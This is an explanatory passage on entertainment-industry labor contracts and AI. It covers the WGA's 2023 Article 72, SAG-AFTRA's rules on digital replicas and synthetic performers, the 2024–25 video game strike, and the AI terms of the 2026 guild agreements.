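Unscripted television has developed largely outside the writers' contract. Its producers employ people who choose scenes, arrange them into stories and write questions or narration, but usually call them story producers or editors rather than writers. The WGA has argued that much of this work is writing. In 2006 about a dozen such workers on *America's Next Top Model* struck for guild representation, and the show continued without them. In 2007 the guild asked the studios to cover reality shows and animation, but it withdrew both demands in January 2008 to get talks moving again. The studios were not legally required to bargain over adding new groups to the unit.

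Writers' strikes have given networks a reason to buy unscripted shows. The 1988 strike left Fox short of scripted programs, so it picked up *Cops*, which began in March 1989. NBC revived *The Apprentice* with celebrities during the strike of 2007–08. But *Survivor* reached CBS in 2000, when writers were not on strike, and unscripted shows, which were cheaper to make in any year, kept multiplying in years without strikes. Writers gave up work to win better terms, but their strikes also gave networks time to try shows that did not need them, which probably hastened a change that would have happened anyway.

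Hosts of these programs often work under a SAG-AFTRA contract that descends from AFTRA's agreements for live television, while contestants usually have no union. Whether contestants are employees is in dispute. In December 2024 an NLRB regional office issued a complaint treating contestants on Netflix's *Love Is Blind* as misclassified employees. Talk and quiz shows have long had guild writers, but the WGA had no minimum terms for such shows on streaming services until 2023.

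In animation, which union represents a worker depends partly on the studio. The Animation Guild, a local of the stage and film technicians' union, represents artists and many writers at the older studios. The WGA represents the writers of some prime-time series, including *The Simpsons*, which it brought under contract in 1998. Writers of similar scripts can therefore have different benefits. WGA writers receive residuals personally, while residuals under the technicians' contracts go to the union's benefit plans. The voice actors on either kind of show may belong to SAG-AFTRA.

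Union coverage is even more fragmented in video games. In 1995 the WGA negotiated residuals for film and television material reused in interactive works, but those terms do not cover writers hired by game companies to write new games. SAG-AFTRA's contracts for game performers, who struck over AI in 2024, apply only to companies that sign them. Programmers, artists and testers have begun to organize, often with the Communications Workers of America and usually one studio at a time.

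Many online creators have no employer to bargain with. The National Labor Relations Act does not protect independent contractors, and self-employed people who fix prices together can face antitrust claims. Since 2021, SAG-AFTRA has offered a contract for creators who make sponsored videos. The contract lets them count some of that income toward union benefits, but it cannot make YouTube or TikTok negotiate over how they pay creators or promote their videos.

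Micro-dramas, also called vertical programs, are serials with episodes of a minute or two that viewers watch on an upright phone. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes a clause about them in SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract with the studios. If a studio begins making vertical programs on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, it may publish recommendations for people to consider when they negotiate on their own.

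The promise is weak, since the remedy for failed talks is public advice and the contract runs until June 2030. In the meantime, vertical programs made by the studios fall under existing terms for cheaper internet productions, which leave pay to individual negotiation. But the clause commits the studios to treating the format as a possible subject for bargaining, and better terms could follow, as they did for streaming series. However, vertical programs are cheap by design, and most of the companies that popularized them do not belong to the AMPTP, so the studios may never make enough of them to trigger the clause.

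Choreographers did better in the same contract. The studios recognized SAG-AFTRA as the choreographers' exclusive bargaining representative and agreed to pay their pension and health contributions, though the contract sets no minimum rates. SAG-AFTRA had already negotiated coverage for dancers in music videos in 2012. Choreographers' work did not arise from new technology, and they had worked for decades in film and television alongside unionized dancers. Their case shows that studios can voluntarily agree to enlarge a bargaining unit.

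### When software does part of the work

A bargaining unit does not formally shrink when software takes over some of its tasks. Its members keep their union, and the employer must still bargain with it. But under the newspaper and television cases, an employer may move tasks elsewhere once bargaining has deadlocked, unless the contract forbids it. The Nashville ruling protected the typographers' right to a union, although, according to the ruling, typesetting had largely disappeared from newspapers as a skilled trade. Such a union represents the same people at first, then fewer as they retire or lose their jobs.

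New employees who run the software do not automatically join the unit. A federal appeals court refused to let the NLRB add a newspaper's website staff to an existing unit without a vote, even though their work was related to that of the paper's other employees, according to KMM's *Fourth Circuit Rules Web Site Employees Cannot Accrete to Unit* (2001). The Antelope Valley test prevents an employer from insisting that people who take over a unit's work stay outside it, but it does not help a union when software, rather than a person, takes over the work. A role filled by a synthetic, a computer-made character that copies no identifiable performer, adds no member to the performers' unit.

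New technology sometimes moves work to the customer. In *Winchell Co*, a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) case, a typesetting firm's customers had begun doing the first steps of the job on desktop computers. The NLRB found that the firm's own investment in such computers had changed its business "by degree not kind," since it still produced the finished printing. That finding favors the union, because employers generally have to bargain over changes that don't alter the nature of the business. A producer who generates a first draft with AI and hires a writer to fix it is in much the same position as those customers, and the studio is still making films. But desktop work made up only 2 percent of the typesetter's sales in 1992, and the NLRB might see a change in kind if customers or producers did most of the work themselves.

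AI could also revive disputes between unions. If a visual-effects artist uses AI to generate a crowd that extras would once have played, both the artist's union and SAG-AFTRA could claim the work. If either went on strike to take it from the other, the NLRB would presumably have to choose between them under the 1961 ruling, and industry custom would be of little help. If no other employees are involved, the dispute is between the union and the company, and the union may strike over it when its contract expires.

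## The first AI clauses, 2023–2025

When the WGA's leaders began planning for the 2023 negotiations, their priorities were minimum pay, residuals and the size of writing staffs, not generative AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could produce a rough scene or plot outline, and by spring many members feared that studios would use such software to write scripts. David Goodman, who co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee, told Brookings that the subject went "from nobody talking about it to everyone talking about it."

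In a status report dated May 1, the day the talks failed, the WGA (2023) set out demands that came close to a ban on AI. AI would not be allowed to write or rewrite "literary material," the contract's term for scripts, treatments and the other writing it covers. AI output could not serve as source material, which is normally a novel or article that a writer adapts, and which affects the writer's credit. Companies could not train AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all of these demands and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers went on strike on May 2.

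Two days into the strike, the AMPTP (2023) said that AI raised hard legal and creative questions that needed more discussion, and that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person. It added that writers wanted to use AI themselves without losing credit. These were fair points, but the refusal to negotiate alarmed the guild's members. Molly Kinder, who wrote the Brookings study, thinks the refusal may have been a strategic mistake and reports that several studio executives later acknowledged this.

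Kinder also writes that federal law allowed the studios to refuse, because management has the right to choose technology. The law on automation is less settled than that, and some of what the guild wanted, such as full pay for a writer who revises an AI draft, clearly concerns wages.

### The road to a settlement

The actors went on strike on July 14. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told reporters that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and use the scans "for the rest of eternity in any project they want."

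The studios denied this the same day. The AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023) said that a company could use the scan only in the film for which it had hired the actor. Any other use would require the actor's consent and a negotiated payment. Five days later, the AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) said that the studios had also offered to get specific consent in advance, both to create a replica and to use it. The two sides therefore agreed on the principle of consent before the strike was a week old. They still had to settle how much the studios would pay and whether the union would have any say over characters not modeled on a particular person.

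The writers' AI terms took shape in August. On August 11, 102 days into the strike, the AMPTP (2023) offered to agree that AI output was not literary material and would not reduce a writer's pay or credit. The companies would tell writers when material they were given came from AI, and would not require anyone to write with AI. The WGA called this real movement, but complained in its *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) that the studios still refused to regulate the use of scripts to train AI.

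Four studio chief executives joined the talks on September 20, and the two sides reached a deal within days. The final contract kept the August terms and added a few that the studios' published offer had not included, chiefly twice-yearly meetings and a clause that left the question of training open. The writers therefore probably gained more on AI in the first three months of the strike than in the last six weeks, when they won more on staffing and streaming pay.

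The writers' strike lasted 148 days, and members returned to work on September 27. They approved the contract on October 9 with 99 percent in favor, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The actors' strike ended on November 9 after 118 days. The union's national board approved the deal with 86 percent in favor, and the law firm DLA Piper (2023) reports that 78.33 percent of voting members ratified it on December 5.

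### What the writers' clause says

Article 72 of the 2023 agreement, which the WGA (2023) published in full, contains the writers' AI terms. It first states that neither generative AI nor "traditional AI," such as the software used in visual effects, is a person, so neither is a writer and their output is not literary material.

The clause determines what AI output counts as, but it does not forbid a studio to generate a script, or even to film one without hiring a writer. DLA Piper's *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023) overstates the clause by summarizing it as meaning that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material. The main obstacles to replacing writers are copyright and staffing rules. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only human work, so a studio might not own a script that software wrote. The same contract also requires at least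 three writer-producers on most series, though not where one writer or team writes every episode.

The rules on a writer's own use of AI are firmer. A company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use software that generates text that would count as literary material if a writer had written it. It may require other software, such as a plagiarism checker. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. If the company agrees, the resulting script counts as the writer's own literary material. Kinder writes that the contract lets writers decide whether and how to use AI, but either the writer or the company can refuse. The writer's right to refuse is also hard to enforce against informal pressure, since a producer can favor people who work quickly with AI without making its use a condition of employment.

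The guild had asked for a ban on training AI on scripts and got a reservation of rights. Both sides agreed that the law was uncertain and kept whatever legal claims they had. In Article 72's example, writers who have retained certain rights in their original work may still argue that training AI on it infringes those rights. The clause did not stop a company from training on its scripts or require it to pay for doing so.

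The guild can enforce Article 72 through the contract's grievance and arbitration procedure, but it first has to learn of a violation. Only the company knows for certain where a draft came from, and a writer who receives AI text without being told may never notice. If the guild asks, the companies must meet with it at least twice a year, under confidentiality agreements, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI. The article also preserves the guild's right under federal labor law to demand the information it needs to enforce the terms. By 2025 the guild had met individually with every major studio, according to its magazine, *Written By*. In its member guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA asks writers to report any AI material they are given and advises them to refuse when a studio wants to use AI to transcribe a pitch, because the transcript amounts to unpaid written work.

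### A studio hands a writer an AI draft

If a studio generates a complete screenplay with AI and hires a writer to revise it, Article 72 requires the studio to tell the writer that AI produced the draft. The studio must also pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the additional sum due to a writer who starts with no assigned material, even though this writer started with a full draft. The article's first example covers almost exactly this case.

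Brookings puts the highest minimum for an original screenplay at just over $160,000, and a rewrite pays little more than a quarter of that, so the rule could be worth up to about $115,000 to a writer. The AI draft also doesn't count as source material when the guild determines screen credit, and it doesn't take away the writer's "separated rights," the additional rights that authors of original stories keep, such as payments for sequels.

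If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second writer gets the ordinary rewrite fee and the first writer's work counts toward the credits. In August the studios had complained that this gives a guild member better terms for revising an AI draft than for revising a person's. A member who revises a script that the studio bought from a British writer outside the contract has no such protection. But the studio has paid the British writer for the first draft, and the AI rule exists to stop studios from avoiding that fee.

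Kinder argues that because the rule makes studios pay the same whether or not they supply an AI draft, they have reason to use one only when it improves the script. The argument holds for the first writer's minimum fee, but less clearly for other writers' pay. Studio films often pass through several writers, and Article 72 does not stop a studio from having AI produce the third draft instead of hiring a third writer. A separate term helps a little by guaranteeing a paid second draft to screenwriters who earn no more than twice the minimum. Highly paid writers benefit less from the AI rule because it sets only a minimum, so a studio that already has a draft may offer them less than their usual fee.

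The definition also has a gap, because the rule applies only to AI material that nobody has "previously published or exploited." To keep a studio from publishing an AI story as an e-book and then hiring a writer to adapt it as if it were a novel, the companies promised not to publish AI material "for the purposes of evading this provision," but the guild would have to prove that purpose. An AI novel that an unrelated publisher had put out for its own reasons would fall outside the rule.

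### Replicas and synthetics

Performers faced a different problem because AI can copy a particular person. Their contract's rules for a digital replica depend on how the studio made it, and a separate rule covers synthetic performers.

| Type | What the studio must do | What the studio may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica, made in connection with a performer's job on a film or series | Give 48 hours' notice before a scan, get consent for a reasonably specific use, and pay for the days the performer would have worked | Own the replica, and alter finished scenes without new consent if they stay substantially as scripted and performed |
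| Independently created replica, used in a production on which the performer is not otherwise working | Get consent and negotiate a fee | Skip both where the First Amendment protects the use, as in parody |
| Background actor replica | Give notice, get consent, and pay a full day's wage for a visit that consists only of the scan | Add the replica to crowds in the same production |
| Synthetic in a human role | Notify the union and bargain over payment | Use the synthetic even if the talks fail |

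Performers do not own their employment-based replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares the arrangement to the reuse of film clips, which a studio owns but cannot use in another production without the actor's consent and a payment. The studio needs new consent for each new project and for any use that differs from the one the performer agreed to. If the studio goes bankrupt, the buyer of its assets needs consent too. For a television series, the studio can get consent for several episodes at once, but SAG-AFTRA tells members that the studio must identify each episode and describe how the replica will be used in it. Dubbing needs no new consent, because the older contracts already allowed it. If the performer has died, the studio must get consent from whoever represents the estate.

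Paying actors for the days their replicas save removes most of the wage incentive to replace them. If a replica appears in scenes that would have taken three days to film, an actor on the 2023 minimum of $1,158 a day would earn $3,474, plus residuals. But the studio estimates how many days it saved. It still saves on locations, sets and crews, and the drivers and makeup artists who lose those days of work get nothing under the actors' contract.

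The clause on synthetic performers is the weakest. It applies when a computer-made character gives the clear impression of being a real performer, no actor plays or voices it, and nobody could recognize it as a particular person. The union can ask for money or try to persuade the studio to hire an actor, but it cannot veto the character or, normally, strike over it while the contract is in force.

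Individual performers have a claim only in a narrow case. According to SAG-AFTRA's list of contract gains, a producer needs consent if it prompts an AI system with a performer's name and features and the result recognizably shows that person's eyes, ears, nose or mouth. This rule gives no claim to an actor whose films were only among the thousands used to train the system.

The issue became more than hypothetical in September 2025, when a company called Particle6 presented a synthetic performer named Tilly Norwood at the Zurich Film Festival and said that talent agencies were interested in representing it (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026). SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor and reminded signatory producers that they had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. Producers that had never signed a union contract could cast Norwood without doing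 either.

### A background actor is scanned

The minimum daily rate for background actors rose to $208 in November 2023. If a studio also wants to scan an actor, it must say so at least 48 hours beforehand, or at the time of hiring if that is later. The request must be conspicuous, for example in a separate rider or in capital letters, and must describe what the replica will do. The actor can refuse, but the contract apparently doesn't stop a studio from hiring only people who agree, and an extra who needs the day's work is in a poor position to object.

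If the studio brings the actor in only for the scan, it pays for a full day, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If it later gives the replica a principal role, the actor gets a principal's rate for the estimated days, so three days at the minimum would again pay $3,474. The contract does not seem to require further payment for adding the replica to another crowd in the same film. To use the replica in a different film, the studio must get new consent and pay again.

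On this last point, the final terms are close to what the studios said in July they had already offered. The more valuable protection for extras may be the rule that a studio must fill a minimum number of background jobs on union terms, without counting replicas. The 2023 contract raised the West Coast minimum to match the East Coast's, which is 85 a day on a feature film. SAG-AFTRA expected this to create 10,700 more days of union work a year. In a crowd of 300, the first 85 must be real people on union pay, and the studio can fill the other 215 places with replicas. Studios could already hire nonunion extras for those places, so many of the jobs at risk belong to people the union doesn't cover.

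If the studio misuses the replica, the union can file a grievance on the actor's behalf, but it has no sure way of finding out about the misuse. In July 2024 SAG-AFTRA was still talking to companies about technology that could track replicas. The contract also has no rules on how studios must store the scans. The union had won such rules in a separate agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, but in film and television it had to rely on state privacy laws.

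### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA bargains over video games with a separate group of companies that includes Activision, Electronic Arts and Take-Two. That contract expired in November 2022, and the performers went on strike on July 26, 2024, after more than a year and a half of talks. AI was almost the only issue left. The companies said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals.

Much of the argument was about motion-capture performers, whom players never see. They wear sensors so that animators can transfer their movements to a soldier or a monster. A rule that covers only a recognizable face or voice does not protect them, so the union wanted consent and payment for their work as well.

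The strike lasted until June 11, 2025, more than twice as long as the writers'. Games take years to make, so publishers could postpone recording sessions or recast some characters, and delays cost them less than they cost television networks. Meanwhile, the union let members work for companies that accepted its AI terms, which kept some people employed and showed that parts of the industry could work under them.

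About 95 percent of voting members approved the new contract in July. Pay rose immediately by a little over 15 percent. Companies must get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they use them, and performers can suspend their consent to the creation of new material during a strike. The film and television contract was weaker on this point, because studios could still go ahead during a strike with any use an actor had agreed to beforehand. Replicas could therefore have helped studios continue some work through a strike.

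Much of the industry appears to lie outside such contracts. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of game developers in which half worked at a studio that used generative AI. About 57 percent thought unionizing was important, but only 23 percent belonged to a union or had heard unionizing discussed at work.

The dispute over the AI-voiced Darth Vader in *Fortnite* began in May 2025, while the performers were still on strike. The character talked with players in a copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge, which it reportedly dropped that summer, over the members who had previously imitated Jones's Vader in games. Consent was not at issue because Jones's family had agreed to the use. The 2023 film terms rest largely on individual consent, which protects the person AI copies but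 does little for the performer who would otherwise have had the job.

### Did the unions settle for too little?

Kinder calls the writers' contract a victory that matters for all workers. Other unions can cite it when an employer refuses to discuss AI, and can borrow its terms. She also thinks that rules protecting pay and credit make people more willing to experiment with the technology. But she gives good reasons to doubt that many other unions could repeat the writers' success. Unions represented only 6 percent of private-sector workers in 2023, and few bargain with a whole industry at once.

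Copyright law also helped the writers. Studios need human authors to own their scripts, so they gave up little by agreeing that software is not a writer. A call center company has no comparable reason to keep people. Copyright may also help explain why the actors did less well on synthetic performers, since a film with human writers and directors does not lose its copyright because one of its characters is computer-made.

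Some actors thought the union should have refused synthetics altogether. Justine Bateman, a former board member, compared the clause to the truck drivers' union accepting self-driving trucks, and pointed out that a synthetic pays no dues and brings in no pension or health contributions. She also compared it to the WGA allowing ChatGPT to write whole scripts, although Article 72 does not forbid that. Ann-Marie Johnson, a board member who voted against the deal, said that only humans should appear in what the industry makes for the public. Crabtree-Ireland answered that the union had never managed to block a technology and would do better to channel it. The musicians' experience with records supports him. The East Coast longshoremen, who have kept fully automated equipment out of their ports by contract, are a counterexample, though a studio can move its work more easily than a port can.

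The lower ratification vote shows that many actors were unhappy, but the contract also covered pay and residuals, so the vote doesn't show how many objected to the AI terms.

Emma May and Britt Paris of Rutgers University make a related criticism. They compared the union's documents and statements with news coverage of the actors' strike. According to Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*, they concluded that technology companies and the press had made AI seem inevitable, and that this weakened the union's position. Crabtree-Ireland's answer to Bateman fits their description. But a study of what people wrote and said cannot show what the studios would have conceded to a union that demanded a ban. The writers began by demanding something close to a ban, struck for 148 days, and got rules on AI's use.

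According to the university's summary, May and Paris also want the law to treat technology more broadly as a permissive subject of bargaining, so that workers have more say. Under current law that would be a step backward, since a union cannot lawfully strike over a permissive subject. Making AI a mandatory subject would serve their aim better.

### What studios and writers have done since

Much of the AI use that studios have disclosed falls outside the 2023 clauses. In July 2025 Netflix said it had used generative AI to create a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*. The shot did not replace an actor or a writer, so neither guild's terms applied, although it may well have reduced work for visual-effects artists.

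There were few earlier examples. Screen Daily found that television producers rarely discussed their use of AI, and that uncertainty about copyright made large companies cautious. The BBC tried using AI to write marketing messages for *Doctor Who* and stopped after viewers complained. Companies' silence is hard to interpret, because those that fear a backlash have reason not to discuss their use of AI. In a 2024 survey of executives that Kyi and her co-authors cite, a quarter of creative businesses had adopted generative AI, compared with 3.9 percent of businesses generally. Three quarters of those surveyed expected it to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs.

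There is even less evidence about writers' use of AI. The Nordisk Film and TV Fond surveyed members of the Nordic writers' guilds in 2024, and just over 40 percent of the more than 220 who replied said they used AI tools in their work. Respondents chose whether to answer and don't work under the American contract, so the figure is weak evidence of AI use in Hollywood. An American writer who uses AI without the studio's permission also breaks Article 72, and so has a reason not to admit it in a survey.

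The question Article 72 left open has become the most actively disputed one. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a model on its film and television library, which includes work by guild members. In December the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to act against AI companies that were using writers' work without permission. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but they were defending their own copyrights, and the 2023 contract did not expressly entitle writers to a share of any money recovered in such a lawsuit.

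## The AI terms of the 2026 contracts

All three guilds settled in 2026 without a strike, and each agreed to a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. The writers' agreement is dated April 4, four weeks before their old contract expired, and members approved it on April 24. SAG-AFTRA opened talks on February 9, recessed on March 15 and resumed on April 27, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The union reached a deal on May 2, which members ratified on June 4. The directors reached theirs on June 9 and ratified it on June 25.

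SAG-AFTRA members approved their contract with 91.42 percent of returned ballots in favor, compared with 78.33 percent in 2023. But only about 19 percent of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*), so roughly 17 percent of all eligible members voted for the contract. The low turnout could mean that members were content or that they thought the result was certain. Directors Guild leaders told members that their vote was "overwhelmingly" in favor (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*).

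The studios proposed the fourth year because they wanted stability, and according to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, the union agreed only after the employers made it worthwhile. But the extra year means that any AI clause that proves weak will bind the unions until 2030. Before the 2023 contract, AI took only about six months to become a strike issue.

### Health plans and the "Tilly Tax"

The guilds bargained during a slump in production, when their health plans were short of money. According to WGA figures, the cost of care under the writers' main plan had risen 13 percent a year since 2019, while fewer writers were working. A writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year to generate contributions that covered the average cost of care, but could qualify for coverage by earning $46,759.

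The writers won a projected $321 million more for their health fund over four years, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. When they last sought more for the fund, in 2017, they got a projected $66 million over three years. This time they also accepted higher premiums from 2027 and a first-year raise of only 1.5 percent in most minimum pay, compared with 5 percent in the first year of the 2023 contract. AI took up much less of the agreement. One of the 30 numbered items in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) adds a single paragraph about it.

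AI was a more urgent issue for performers, mainly because of the publicity around Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress." TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes a proposal the union was expected to make in response, known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax." A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role. The aim was to remove the savings that make synthetic performers attractive.

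The charge would have resembled the musicians' royalty of 1944. It would have applied to producers who did not hire anyone, whereas the musicians' later television fee applied to producers who did.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the charge was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. Advertisers had already accepted a similar charge in SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract. According to DLA Piper (2025), a producer who uses a synthetic alongside at least one human on-camera principal must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions based on them. If everyone in the commercial is synthetic, the producer and the union negotiate the amount. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) adds that producers may generally use synthetics as long as saving money is not their main reason, and that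 the fees go to the union's pension and health funds.

A formula existed, but the studios would not apply it to films and series. Instead, they accepted limits on when they may use a synthetic at all. In earlier rounds, the studios had usually been more willing to pay for a technology than to accept limits on it. They may have found these limits easy to accept because, by their own account, they were not yet doing what the limits restricted.

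### What counts as a synthetic

The new contract shortens the 2023 term "synthetic performer" to "Synthetic." According to an excerpt from the union's summary that the Association of Talent Agents published, the definition still covers only a character that gives the clear impression of a real performer, is not recognizable as a particular person and has no human voice. The definition also requires that the producer made the character with generative AI, intended it to look real and hired no human performer for the role.

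Each condition excludes some characters. A monster or a talking dog does not look like a human performer, and an artist can build a convincing human figure with older visual-effects software, without generative AI. A character that resembles a real actor falls under the rules for replicas. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin to members about the 2023 contract, a computer-made character with a live performer's voice was not a synthetic performer either.

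The exception for voices could matter a good deal, because a producer could generate a character's face and body and hire one actor to speak the lines. The producer would pay the actor under the union's contract but would not have to justify replacing the rest of the performance.

### "Significant additional value"

The 2026 agreement keeps the 2023 duty to notify the union and bargain over payment. In the new agreement, the studios also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to do the work the contracts cover. They say they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series.

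A statement of intent is weaker than a prohibition, but the union can take a producer to arbitration for violating any of these commitments, including the schedule for notice and bargaining.

The agreement doesn't define "significant additional value," according to TheWrap. It does require the producer to show that the synthetic adds significant value beyond what a replica of a real performer could provide, because a digital replica may count as a human performance.

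That comparison rules out the most obvious argument for using a synthetic. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetics by citing things that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. A replica can do those things too, and a studio that uses one needs the performer's consent and has to pay. He added that the two technologies differed very little in what they could do. If he is right, a synthetic will rarely pass the test on technical grounds. He suggested that one might pass if the character in the story is itself artificial.

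It is less clear whether saving money counts as value. The commercials contract addresses this directly, with a test of whether cost was the main motive. The film and television summary refers only to value "to the motion picture." The union can argue that a smaller payroll does nothing for the audience, and a producer can reply that money saved on one role pays for a better battle scene. Arbitrators' decisions on this will probably determine how effective the test is.

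### An AI-generated hotel clerk

Suppose a studio is making a film in which a hotel clerk checks in the main character, speaks four lines and never appears again. An actor could do the job in a day, but the studio wants to generate the clerk with AI.

The studio first has to decide whether the clerk is a synthetic. The clerk is a synthetic if it looks human, resembles no known performer and speaks in a generated voice. It apparently is not one if the studio hires someone to voice it. A metal robot clerk in a film set in the future is not one either, because nobody would mistake it for an actor.

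The studio must then notify SAG-AFTRA and begin bargaining. It has to explain what a generated clerk would add that an actor could not, and it would struggle to do so for an ordinary clerk. Even for a clerk who ages 40 years during the conversation, it would have to explain why it could not hire an actor and use a replica for the aging. If the studio makes a good case, the two sides still have to bargain over payment.

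Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. For a role this small, the delay is probably a bigger deterrent than the payment. The studio would save little more than one day's pay for an actor, and it might have to delay shooting to do so. The minimum daily rate was $1,158 in 2023 and has since risen. The delay matters less if the studio generates the clerk during editing, when no crew is waiting.

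If the talks fail and the studio uses the clerk anyway, the union can seek damages that are not necessarily limited to what an actor would have earned. With that limit, a studio that broke the rule would owe about as much as one that had hired an actor, and only if the union complained. The agreement sets no figure, so an arbitrator could award just the $1,158 minimum. Ten times that would still be only $11,580, but an arbitrator might go higher for a studio that ignored the rule repeatedly.

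The summary provides for damages but does not mention a power to remove the clerk from the film. The union may detect violations of this rule more easily than misuse of a replica, because the clerk appears on screen and nobody has been paid for the role.

For a leading role, however, a month of bargaining would be a small burden compared with the benefits of a synthetic star, which a studio could own outright and use in sequels for decades without paying a salary. The union would have to rely on the value test and the risk of a large award. Crabtree-Ireland thinks the studios' uncertainty about both is itself a deterrent. The uncertainty is a risk for the union too, because an early loss in arbitration could give other studios a favorable definition of "value" to use.

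These terms bind only companies that have signed the union's contract. A streaming service that has signed could presumably still license a finished film with a synthetic star from a company that has not.

### New rules for replicas

The performers also closed several gaps in the 2023 rules on digital replicas. The first concerned replicas made without a scan, which software can now build from footage a production has already shot. The new agreement makes clear that these replicas have the same protections as scanned ones, so a studio cannot avoid asking for consent by skipping the scan.

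The earlier contract also left a gap in the rule that lets studios alter a finished scene without new consent if it stays as scripted. It did not say which script, so a studio could have rewritten a scene after filming it and then argued that the altered performance matched the script. Now the script must be one the performer had received by the last day of filming the scene.

Studios will also need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a replica, but only for productions that begin filming on or after July 1, 2027. This gives on-screen actors control over the use of their voices in other languages, but it helps the dubbing actor who would otherwise have recorded the part only if the on-screen actor refuses.

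The 2023 contract left the fee for an independently created replica entirely to negotiation. The 2026 contract requires a fee of at least the minimum for a day's work, plus residuals if a live performance of the same kind would have earned them. Without that minimum fee, a little-known actor might have sold the use of a replica for much less than a day's pay, which would have made the replica cheaper than the actor.

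The strike rule matters most for the union's bargaining power. During a strike, a studio may not use a performer's replica where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. The new film and television rule applies to everyone automatically, whereas performers under the video game contract must each suspend their own consent.

The rule still lets studios make the small alterations that never required consent. It also does not mention synthetics, which require no one's consent because they do not copy real people. A studio that wanted new performances during a strike would have more reason than usual to generate synthetics, and the union would have to rely on whatever terms of its expired contract remained in force.

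The remaining changes deal with how studios handle replicas. Studios must give access only to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized copying. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for it unless the union approves the new owner. Studios may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. Before asking to scan someone, they must also have a business reason they can articulate. They don't have to volunteer it, so a background actor who is nervous about asking may never hear it.

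### When a studio licenses work to train AI

The writers' 2026 contract keeps the 2023 reservation of rights on AI training. It also requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train an AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any," under a confidentiality agreement.

Neither the memorandum nor the guild's own summary contains a consent requirement, although some news summaries described this as one. The memorandum does not entitle writers to a share of the money. It also does not require the company to give notice before it signs, so the guild may learn of a license only after the terms are final.

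The duty applies only if a license meets every condition in the clause:

| Condition in the writers' clause | What falls outside it |
|---|---|
| The company grants a license | Training the company's own model, or an AI company's use of scripts without permission |
| The license goes to a non-affiliated third party | A license to another business with the same parent company |
| The license provides for payment to the company | A license granted for nothing |
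| The AI system is public-facing and commercially available | A private model for the studio's own productions |
| The purpose is to create new outputs | A system that only sorts or searches scripts |
| The guild's contract covers the scripts | Work written for a company that has not signed |

The second condition could matter for technology companies. The memorandum's list of companies includes Amazon Studios and an Apple subsidiary, whose parent companies both develop AI models. If Amazon Studios supplied scripts to another part of Amazon, it would probably not have to tell the guild. The fourth condition would probably exclude an arrangement like Lionsgate's 2024 deal with Runway if the resulting model served only the studio's own filmmakers.

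The performers' clause is nearly the same as the writers', but it covers performances in the picture or soundtrack instead of scripts and leaves out the condition about new outputs. The similarity is typical of pattern bargaining, since the writers had settled a month earlier.

The clauses still give the guilds some of the access to companies' deals that the writers sought in 2007. A guild that knows what AI companies pay for a film library can use those figures to ask for a percentage in 2030. The clause also preserves each side's rights under federal labor law, so the guild can argue that pay for training is a mandatory subject of bargaining, and the companies can argue that it is not.

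### Directors and voice actors

The directors had a stronger starting point than the actors, because the studios had agreed in 2023 that a person must do the work of a director. The new contract renews that promise, according to the Directors Guild of America's *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026). It also gives directors control over AI-generated footage and sets up an employer-funded training program in new skills. The law firm Jackson Lewis adds in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* that studios must tell the guild more about their use of AI and about licenses to train commercial systems on its members' work.

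Control over AI footage extends a director's existing creative authority to AI-generated shots, but does not necessarily limit how many a studio can make. The guild also represents assistant directors and production managers, who could lose work as generated shots replace days on location. This may be one reason the guild wanted the training program.

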